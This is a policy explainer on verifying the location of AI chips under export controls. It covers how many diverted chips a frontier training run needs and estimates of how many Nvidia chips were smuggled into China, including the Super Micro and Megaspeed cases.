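# Which chip diverters location verification must defeat to constrain frontier AI training

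## What chip location verification checks and whom it must stop

Location verification is any method that lets someone outside a data centre confirm where a chip is. It is being considered for export control because the United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers and front companies still get them there. One purpose is to keep a country from training frontier AI models (models that take about as much computation as the largest of their time) on chips it was not supposed to have. How strong the check must be depends on who is moving the chips. A state can lease private cables and take a chip apart in a laboratory, so it may defeat a check that stops a courier. A check that would stop a state costs more and takes years longer to build.

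### Why governments control AI chips, and how the chips go astray

AI chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make this their main argument for governing AI through its hardware. They add that very few firms can supply the chips and, citing the research group Epoch AI, that the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the last decade. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, began restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. It issued further restrictions a year later.

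Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export rules forbid, by smuggling, false paperwork or resale. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025). A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and then the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia and the firms that build its chips into servers are liable for a later resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert the chips, though BIS expects exporters to investigate warning signs.

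### The delay-based check

GPS is the obvious way to find a chip, and a poor one. Satellite signals rarely get through the walls and metal of a data centre, and they are easy to fake: Brass and Aarne (2024), in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cite researchers who built a working GPS spoofer for about $200. Methods that place a device by its internet address or by nearby wifi networks fare no better, and one demonstration of how to fool them cost less than $120. Brass and Aarne recommend timing instead. A delay-based check works like this:

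1. A landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place, opens an encrypted connection to the chip and sends it a challenge, a message that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature.
3. The server confirms that the signature came from that particular chip's key, and records how long the exchange took.
4. The operator of the server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

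The conversion rests on the speed of a signal in optical fibre, about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond:

D = 200 km/ms × T

Here T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds and D is the maximum distance in kilometres. If the round trip takes 4 ms, T is 2 ms and the chip lies within 400 km of the server. It may be much closer, because the 4 ms also includes any detours on the route and the time the chip takes to sign.

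The check depends on the chip's signature as much as on the timing, because without the signature any computer near the landmark could answer on the chip's behalf. Chipmakers already build attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret stored key, into their data-centre products for commercial reasons, so a delay-based check needs new firmware but no new silicon. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has already run on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and that Nvidia is developing its own.

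With several landmarks, an operator can draw a circle around each and see where the circles overlap. Export enforcement can use fewer landmarks, because it usually only has to establish whether a chip could be in a forbidden country. Brass and Aarne give an example using measured delays between real data centres. A Japanese company buys a chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, its signal takes 4.665 ms one way, which puts it within 933 km of Osaka and so outside China. That circle does include part of North Korea, but Brass and Aarne dismiss the possibility because a chip on North Korea's limited internet links could hardly reach Osaka in under 5 ms. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 ms, and the circle grows to 4,848 km and no longer rules out China.

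The Shanghai result shows only that the check failed to rule out China, not that the chip is there, because a reply can be slow for many innocent reasons. Internet traffic follows commercial arrangements between networks, which often have little to do with geography. Brass and Aarne give the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai as about 356 ms, slightly more than from Seoul to Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. An owner can also slow the replies on purpose to hide where the chip is. O'Gara and colleagues think this is not much of a problem for a regulator, who can assume the worst about any chip whose replies are too slow to clear it. The owner then has to produce a fast reply, and faking one takes either a faster connection than the public internet or a copy of the chip's key.

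An assume-the-worst rule is tolerable only if honest chips usually pass, and there is little evidence on whether they would. Brass and Aarne consider a stricter formula that uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no radio or laser link could beat. After trying it on real delay measurements, they thought honest chips would fail quite often, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases". They published no count behind that figure, and it applies only to the strict formula, but their Tokyo example makes it believable. At 300 km per millisecond, the same 4.665 ms allows a distance of 1,400 km. A circle that wide around Osaka includes part of north-eastern China, so a chip that never left Tokyo fails the test. The example assumes there is no landmark in Tokyo, and adding one would fix the problem there. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on how many servers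 there are and where they are.

Brass and Aarne expect that at most several dozen landmarks, placed most densely near China and Russia, would be enough to combat smuggling, and they estimate that the whole scheme would cost under $1 million for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate is higher, at under $1 million for the firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Both estimates are very small compared with the large chipmakers' profits.

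### The gap before installation, and the chip registry

A chip in a crate has no power or network connection, so it cannot respond to a landmark server. The delay-based check therefore works only once someone has installed the chip in a data centre and connected it, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that it would miss any diversion in transit. This is a serious gap, because the relabelling and re-export that Grunewald describes happen then. The check can catch the chip later only if the new owner carelessly lets it respond from the wrong place, or if somebody notices that it has never responded. To notice that, a regulator needs a list of the chips that should be responding.

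A chip registry ties each chip's identity to an owner and an approved location. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares it to nuclear material accounting, in which inspectors track declared material from one facility to the next. If a company has bought 10,000 chips and only 9,000 report to the regulator, the regulator needs a registry to know that 1,000 are not reporting and who owns them. A registered chip that has stopped reporting, or never started, is called a non-reporting chip. Some of these chips will simply have broken, but few chips break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs (the type of processor on which most AI runs) at an American supercomputing centre, whose operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a year's breakage would explain nine non-reporting chips in 2,000, but not several hundred. Some data centres also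 keep their machines off the internet for security, which O'Gara and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. A registry can therefore identify suspicious cases, but an inspector still has to check them in person.

A registry also makes it harder to fake a chip's location. The easiest chip to disguise is one registered close to where it really runs. Brass and Aarne give the example of Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave about 100 km from Gdańsk in Poland. Making the location estimate uncertain enough to cover both cities is fairly easy, but a chip registered in Canada and running in South Africa would need an uncertainty so large that it would itself attract attention.

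BIS would have to build the registry, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that it could cover everything. It should ideally include chips that foreign companies re-export from third countries, but BIS would need help from foreign firms and governments to include those, and it may not get that help everywhere.

### Four tiers of diverter

Diverters fall into four tiers. A small-scale smuggler carries or mails a few chips at a time. An organised network runs shell companies and forges labels and documents. A private end buyer is a company that installs and uses the chips, often behind a front company. A state can use intelligence agencies, national telecom networks and hardware laboratories.

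Security researchers more often sort attackers by motive and means. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes three classes of attacker that a mechanism on a chip might face, and Brass and Aarne apply the same classes to location verification. Minimally adversarial attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. Covertly adversarial attackers will spend heavily but also want to avoid discovery. Openly adversarial attackers will spend very heavily and do not care who finds out. The tiers match these classes only roughly.

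| Diverter tier | Nearest adversary class | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale smuggler | Minimally adversarial | Fears arrest, but has usually sold the chip before any check can run |
| Organised network | Covertly adversarial | Can dissolve a shell company, after which discovery costs it little |
| Private end buyer | Covertly adversarial | May fear discovery less if its own government protects it |
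| State | Openly adversarial | May prefer secrecy while it still hopes to import chips |

Brass and Aarne's examples differ somewhat from the tiers. Their minimally adversarial party is an American technology company with a reputation to lose, their covert adversaries are shell companies and firms such as Huawei, and their open adversaries are rogue states and their intelligence agencies. The examples leave out the smuggler with a suitcase, but this matters less than it seems to, because smugglers and smuggling networks seldom run the chips they move. Whoever ends up running a chip has to get it past the landmark server, and that is usually a private buyer or a state.

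Brass and Aarne name a level of protection for each class of adversary: basic measures against minimal adversaries, exceptionally secure software or hardware against covert ones, and provably secure systems against open ones. They expect even an imperfect check to deter minimal adversaries and "probably" covert ones, who would struggle to keep their false locations plausible all the time. Open adversaries would continue, but at greater expense and with occasional exposure. These are expert judgements, and nobody has yet run such a check against real diverters.

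### Three positions on what to build

Some researchers would design location verification to stop networks and private buyers, and would do so soon. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a mechanism people can evade is still worth having if it makes evasion more costly, and they would back the timing check with video and on-site inspections. Brass and Aarne compare such a mechanism to a spam filter, which is useful even though it misses clever messages. Aarne, Fist and Withers would start with firmware updates, then move to tamper-evident chips, on which interference leaves a trace that an inspector can find, and later to chips that resist interference. They think leading firms could develop the hardened versions in 18 months to 4 years. Ansari would settle on tamper evidence as the standard, following the model of the inspectors who verify nuclear agreements.

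Others want mechanisms that can withstand a state from the start. The designs in *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) are meant to resist tampering "even from state-level adversaries", so that rival governments can trust one another's compliance with an agreement on AI. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a related design that spreads thousands of separate security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker has no single point to break. Both respond to the risk of attackers with physical access to the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that someone who holds a chip might extract the key on which a timing check relies. But new hardware requires new generations of chips, and Ansari, working from the 2024 CNAS estimates, allows four more years after development for enough of them to come into use. Few people who favor these designs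 object to using firmware in the meantime. *Embedded Off-Switches* follows a firmware proposal that the same team offered as the fastest route.

A third group opposes any mandate. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, two American industry bodies, asked Congress to reconsider the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification on exported AI chips. They called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and doubted that the bill would achieve its goals. Opponents also fear that a mandate would reduce trust in American products. According to Transformer, Chinese authorities had already questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips, and foreign customers who suspect a back door may turn to Huawei. Critics quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* compare location verification to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption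 device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and that the check decrypts nothing. This answers the Clipper comparison fairly well but does less to address the concern about trust, since a customer's suspicion can lose Nvidia a sale even if it is wrong.

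Much of the dispute over whether to design location verification against private smuggling networks or against states is about how many chips private networks can gather. A check that hinders only these networks is valuable if they can gather enough chips for a frontier training run. But if that takes a state, the check could catch many couriers without affecting the run.

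## How many diverted chips a frontier training run needs

The largest training run with a public estimate would need about 165,000 H100s for 100 days, or about 66,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Several Chinese companies trained capable models in 2026 with a twentieth of that computation or less, which a few thousand H100s could supply in 100 days. The number of chips a diverter needs therefore depends mostly on which of these kinds of training run a government wants to prevent.

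### The chip-count formula

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform. A chip's speed is the number of these it can perform each second. The number of chips follows from a division:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into training over the whole run. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from one another and breakdowns force restarts.

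*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second, the B200 at 2,250 trillion and the B300 at 2,500 trillion. With the H100 rounded to 10^15 FLOP per second, a B200 is about 2.25 H100-equivalents (H100e, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power) and a B300 is about 2.5. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A year later, Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

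The other two inputs here are illustrative assumptions: 35% utilisation and a run of 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so each H100 contributes 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.02 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing 5 × 10^26 by that gives about 165,000 H100s. Smaller runs need proportionally fewer:

| Total FLOP | H100s | B200s | B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 16,500 | 7,300 | 6,600 |
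| 10^26 | 33,000 | 14,700 | 13,200 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 165,000 | 73,000 | 66,000 |

The middle row is the training compute above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a model to the government. The top row is a little below the 6.4 × 10^25 operations Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

The answer moves a good deal with the two assumptions. For a run of Grok 4's size, in H100s:

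| Utilisation | 50 days | 100 days | 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 579,000 | 289,000 | 145,000 |
| 35% | 331,000 | 165,000 | 83,000 |
| 50% | 231,000 | 116,000 | 58,000 |

A developer who is short of chips can train for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs. However, a longer run occupies the chips for more time, and rivals release new models in the meantime.

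The 20% row is realistic for a struggling cluster. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) models a large run on Chinese accelerators, assuming that the chips reach 30% of their rated speed while working and make progress for 40% to 75% of the elapsed time. Together, these give 12% to 22% of rated speed overall. A developer with diverted Nvidia chips would probably do better, since Nvidia's software is much more mature than Huawei's.

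The figures above are for 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100's rated speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second, the figure Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses to define an H100-equivalent. According to Cunningham, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trains in an 8-bit format. A developer who could do the whole run in 8-bit would need about half as many chips, though some of the calculation has to stay at higher precision.

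Erich Grunewald's forecast for 2026 gives a rough check on the table's estimate. He expects China to acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 B300s, mostly through legal imports, and estimates that this could train about six models of Grok 4's scale at once. That is about 53,000 B300s per model, against 66,000 in the table. Either a 124-day run or 43% utilisation would close the gap. His 90% range runs from 150,000 to 600,000 B300s, and the six runs are better read as an indication of scale than as a prediction. No single developer will own all those chips. Blablová and Rahman describe a Chinese industry split among dozens of developers, with a substantial part of its computing power going to inference, or running finished models for users.

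### Where the frontier is, and who trains well below it

Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued for a year after Grok 4, a frontier run in mid-2026 would take about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Completing it in 100 days would require about 830,000 H100s or 330,000 B300s, roughly the total Grunewald expects China to acquire in 2026 by any route.

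It's unclear whether anyone has done such a run, partly because companies publish little. When a developer gives no details, Epoch AI infers the computation from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Sites large enough for such a run exist, or nearly do. The largest single site on Epoch's list of data centres had 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, and Epoch projected 1.1 million for xAI's Colossus 2 by July 2026. At 35% utilisation, a site of that size could repeat the Grok 4 run in about 15 days. But developers may have had better uses for the chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies were putting much of their computing power into experiments, to find better training methods before committing to a large run. Although xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, evaluators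 did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5.

Chinese developers publish more, so outsiders can estimate the computation used in their training runs with a rule of thumb: FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The formula counts only active parameters because the recent Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network to process each token. LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion per token. Cunningham estimates that training it therefore took about one thirty-third of the computation needed for a model that uses all its parameters.

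The rule covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. It leaves out some of the work, so the results are accurate to within an order of magnitude. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) gives the figures for the first model below, and *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026) gives those for DeepSeek's. The last two rows follow Cunningham.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | H100s for 100 days |
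|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | 3,100 |
| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | 48 billion | over 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3,300 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.4 × 10^25 | 7,900 |

The estimate for Kimi K3 is the least certain in the table. Its developer, Moonshot AI, has not said how much text it trained K3 on, so Cunningham used LongCat's figure, and his total is slightly higher than the rule gives. Still, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of twenty for K3 to reach Grok 4's scale.

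The common estimate that a frontier run takes tens of thousands of chips is right for B300s at Grok 4's scale and for H100s at 10^26 FLOP. A run at Grok 4's scale on H100s takes more, and O'Gara and colleagues' figure for frontier systems, more than 100,000 H100s, is closer. The Chinese models in the table each needed only thousands of chips.

Whether those models count as frontier models depends partly on the definition. Western commentators have called K3 frontier-class, according to Cunningham, although it used about a quarter of the computation that triggered reporting under the 2023 order. LongCat performs at the level of the American companies' smaller models. If export controls aim to keep China from matching the largest training runs, the relevant number is 165,000 H100s and rising. Keeping China from training models nearly as good as the best would be harder, because a few thousand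 chips are already enough for the final run, and location checks are unlikely to find every lot of that size.

### What lowers the count

A small run now goes so far mainly because methods have improved. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computation each took to develop. For the computation-heavy ones, that amount has doubled every year. Even so, he thinks caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow this kind of progress dramatically. A developer working with diverted chips also doesn't have to rediscover what others have published.

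Greater training efficiency doesn't necessarily mean that developers will use fewer chips. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that scaling efficiency improved about 2.5 times between K2 and K3. Over the same period, the estimates above imply that Moonshot's training computation grew about eightfold. Moonshot seems to have used its efficiency gains to train a better model, and presumably would have used more chips if it had had them.

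Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, also saves computation because the second model builds on work the first has already done. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek relied on distillation from its own models to train DeepSeek V4.

A developer can also stop pre-training early and then improve the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the training rewards the good ones. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters. By the rule of thumb, its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 800 H100s for 100 days. In mid-2026 DeepSeek released an update with the same architecture and size but more post-training, and said that it substantially outperformed a preview of the much larger V4-Pro on several coding and agent tests. DeepSeek did not publish how much computation the extra training took. If its claim holds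 up, the amount of pre-training computation is becoming a worse guide to how good a model will be.

### What raises it

The formula covers one successful run, but a developer also needs chips for earlier experiments with different designs and data, many of which fail. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent more than twice as much on R&D computing as the final runs of their next models would have cost. Cunningham thinks the final run may be a fifth or less of a programme's total.

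Counting the experiments before the final run and the post-training after it raises the number of chips needed by less than it raises the computation, because the same chips can do all of this work in turn. At 35% utilisation, a year-long programme that takes five times the computation of a Grok 4 run would need about 226,000 H100s, against 165,000 for the final run alone. The length of time the developer must keep the chips increases more, so a diverter who loses them after four months could finish the final run but not the whole programme.

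Serving users also takes chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he equated with about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Cunningham calculates that this fleet could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current paid traffic and much of its post-training. By the formula, pre-training V4-Pro would take only about 1,200 B300s for 100 days. On these estimates, DeepSeek needs about three times as many chips for serving users and post-training as for pre-training its largest model. A state that wanted a model for its own use could skip most of that, but a private company that depends on paying customers could not.

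### Why the chips have to work together

In pre-training, every chip works on part of the same model. The chips must combine their results after each step before any of them can continue, so one slow machine can hold up thousands of others. Mixture-of-experts models add constant traffic, because tokens have to travel to whichever chips hold the right experts. This is why chip designers put so much effort into the connections between chips. Nvidia's NVLink moves data between chips at 900 gigabytes per second, as Blablová and Rahman note, while an ordinary PCIe 4.0 connection moves 64. A home internet line of one gigabit per second carries about 0.125 gigabytes per second, roughly 7,000 times less than NVLink.

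A developer with several sites can reduce the traffic between them by giving each site a complete copy of the model. Each copy trains on its own share of the data, and the sites exchange only their combined updates. Only the chips within each site then need fast connections to one another, though the links between sites must still be very good. NVIDIA describes training its Nemotron-4 340B model at large scale across data centres, splitting the updates into chunks and sending them while the chips were still calculating so that the chips spent less time waiting.

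Large American companies already train models across multiple sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) contrasts Grok 3, which xAI trained at one site, with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across many. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Microsoft has signed deals worth over $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* designs a run far larger than Grok 4's, spread over 23 sites and 4,800 km of fibre, and judges it technically feasible.

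None of this helps a small smuggler much, because every site in that design is a huge data centre and somebody has to lay or lease the fibre. But it does let a large buyer divide a frontier run among, say, five halls with 33,000 H100s each. That might make the chips harder to notice, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* lists loss of detectability among the risks.

### Whether small lots add up

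Diverters could use small lots of chips where they are by training over the ordinary internet. Epoch AI found that the largest such runs were growing about twentyfold a year and that the method could in principle work at frontier scale, but it doubted that anyone would assemble a frontier amount of computing power that way this decade. The runs so far support that doubt. In INTELLECT-1, many contributors in many places trained one model together. Covenant-72B had more than 70 independent contributors and produced a 72-billion-parameter model that scored 67.1 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the leading models of 2023 did far better. 0G, which sells decentralised AI infrastructure, calls Covenant-72B "a genuine milestone". 0G's own larger experiment, with 107 billion parameters, lasted only 4,000 training steps on a simulated one-gigabit connection, and 0G describes it as a proof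 of concept.

The contributors to these projects were volunteers who could work openly. Smuggled chips scattered over a hundred offices would have the same slow connections, and their operators would also have to hide a lot of steady network traffic. A developer with a choice would therefore put the chips in one building.

A buyer can easily combine small lots in one building, including chips smuggled in suitcases, but he has to collect enough before the chips are out of date. Whether he can depends heavily on the size of the run. A lot of 1,000 H100s would supply 0.6% of a Grok 4 run, about 13% of a K3 run and about a third of the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The largest shipments Grunewald describes are 10,000 chips. If those were H100s, one shipment would be enough for K3's final run, and it would take about 17 to match Grok 4's. Mixed lots also provide less useful computing power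 than the sum of their chips, since the fast chips in a tightly linked run have to wait for the slow ones unless the engineers divide the work unevenly.

Smaller lots can also help indirectly, by freeing other chips for a frontier run. In reinforcement learning, most of the work is generating answers on independent copies of the model, which don't need to be near one another. Many experiments and serving users can be spread out in the same way. Cunningham says China's miscellaneous domestic chips can take over such work and leave the large uniform clusters free for the main run. A few hundred smuggled H100s could do the same, though they wouldn't be included in the run's chip count.

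Most buyers will already own chips, so they may need only enough diverted chips to cover their shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, the largest Chinese site on its list, had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026. Under the assumptions used here, an owner with that much computing power would need about 35,000 H100e more for a Grok 4 run. About 14,000 B300s would be enough, if the owner could install them in the same cluster or a well-connected one nearby.

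## Who has moved the most chips to China so far

Organised networks have moved most of the diverted chips traced so far. Two alleged schemes account for about 89% of those chips. One involves people connected with Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Prosecutors have charged three men over the Super Micro scheme, and one has pleaded guilty. Megaspeed has not been charged and denies wrongdoing. Investigators have probably found only a minority of the smuggled chips, so small sellers may matter more than the known cases suggest.

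### Epoch AI's two counts

The fullest public estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), has a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate counts only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

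Epoch counted the same flow in two places. On the diversion side, it looked at chips leaving the legitimate supply chain. It listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, leaving out known failures, and the list came to about 282,000 H100e. It then corrected that total in both directions:

total smuggled = chips in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that investigators find

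Not all of the chips in reported cases reached China, because some allegations are false or exaggerated. Epoch assumed that reports are about 80% accurate and discounted the two largest cases separately. It counted $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of the servers in the Super Micro case, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips apparently missing from Megaspeed. Epoch used a median of 25% for the share of smuggling that investigators find, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, although a note to the study puts the upper end at 60%.

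Nobody has measured that detection rate. Epoch drew partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and reasoned that catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. In a rough version of the calculation, the midpoints of the ranges for the two large cases add up to about 191,000 H100e, or 153,000 after the 80% accuracy discount. Dividing that by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000, while a rate of 80% gives 190,000 and a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million. Epoch's simulation, which repeatedly drew random values for every uncertain input, produced a diversion-side median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate can account for nearly all the width of that interval.

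Epoch estimated the size of the grey market for resold chips inside China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, so vendors advertise and reporters can count them. Epoch multiplied the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000). It allowed for larger vendors between April and July 2025, when the United States blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It also assumed that about 18% of smuggled chips never pass through a vendor because buyers arrange the import themselves. Its median estimate was 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

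The 660,000 figure is a weighted average of the two counts, with more weight on the diversion count. Its interval is narrower than either count's, but some of that precision is doubtful because both counts draw on several of the same cases and much of the same press reporting. Averaging would not cancel out an error in that shared evidence.

Two earlier estimates are lower, though well within Epoch's range. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the median for 2024 is about 140,000 chips. The CNAS model has two routes: shell companies that re-export fairly small lots, and real cloud providers that buy large quantities and re-export part of them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure and modelled 2025 itself in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

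| Median estimate (90% interval) | 2024 | 2025 | Through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, in chips | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | not estimated | not estimated |
| ChinaTalk, in H100e | 140,000 (taken from CNAS) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI, in H100e | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement among the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work, Epoch's resale model follows the CNAS method, and all three rely on many of the same news stories. The estimates also change as new cases become public. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e, and it rose by 30% after prosecutors announced the Super Micro case.

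### Two large cases and many small sellers

Epoch's list has twelve cases, and they differ enormously in size.

| Size of alleged case | Number of cases | H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 H100e | 2 (Super Micro and Megaspeed) | 252,000 | 89% |
| About 10,000 H100e | 1 | 10,000 | 4% |
| 1,000 to 6,000 H100e | 6 | 18,000 | 6% |
| Under 1,000 H100e | 3 | 150 | under 0.1% |

The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for about 111,000. The smallest entry is a college student with six A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Most entries in between are brokers and trading companies that handled a few thousand H100s each. Small-scale smugglers account for very little of the total. Epoch lists no government agency among the alleged diverters.

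In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of export-controlled chips in China, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell them. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stated stock averaged about 1,200 chips per listing for whole servers and 400 per listing for separate cards. Together, the listings implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

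Together, sellers of this size could move many chips. The middle of Epoch's ranges is about 75 vendors each selling about 1,600 chips a year, or 120,000 in total. A vendor could reach 1,600 with six or seven orders of 250. By this estimate, ordinary vendors sold more chips in one year than the 80,000 that the Super Micro scheme allegedly moved in two.

But a hundred vendors may buy from only a handful of importers, so the number of vendors is weak evidence of how many networks bring chips across the border, which is what matters for enforcement outside China. The Financial Times reported that resellers moved more than $1 billion of chips in about three months of 2025, and that one of them, Gate of the Era, handled about $400 million. Super Micro servers were popular on that market, but Epoch could not tell how many came from the alleged Super Micro scheme and how many came through smaller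 smugglers.

### What each large scheme required

Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, the month the United States tightened its controls. In their account, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and the group had them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. The buyer had no room to store or use so many machines, according to the indictment, so the group allegedly staged dummy servers for an inspector.

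The alleged scheme needed people in the right jobs, a front company that could plausibly place billion-dollar orders, brokers with customers waiting in China and, above all, money. The three defendants are a co-founder of Super Micro who sat on its board, a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. On Epoch's conversion, that is about 29,000 H100e in roughly three weeks. Couriers carrying chips in suitcases don't operate at anything like that scale, and few shell companies could finance it without large customers paying in advance.

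Megaspeed presented itself as an ordinary cloud provider, and it did run real data centres. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), whose title refers to a former Megaspeed executive, reports that Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to company filings cited by Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*. Earlier Bloomberg reporting found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch used the difference for the 50,000 chips in its table.

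Singapore's authorities suspect that servers went through Singapore to Malaysia and then on to other places, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that Malaysia is investigating Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, over possible re-exports. If the suspicion is right, the method was the cloud-provider route in the CNAS model, which needs less forgery than the Super Micro scheme did. A cloud company has a good reason to buy tens of thousands of chips, and the ones it does install make the purchases look normal.

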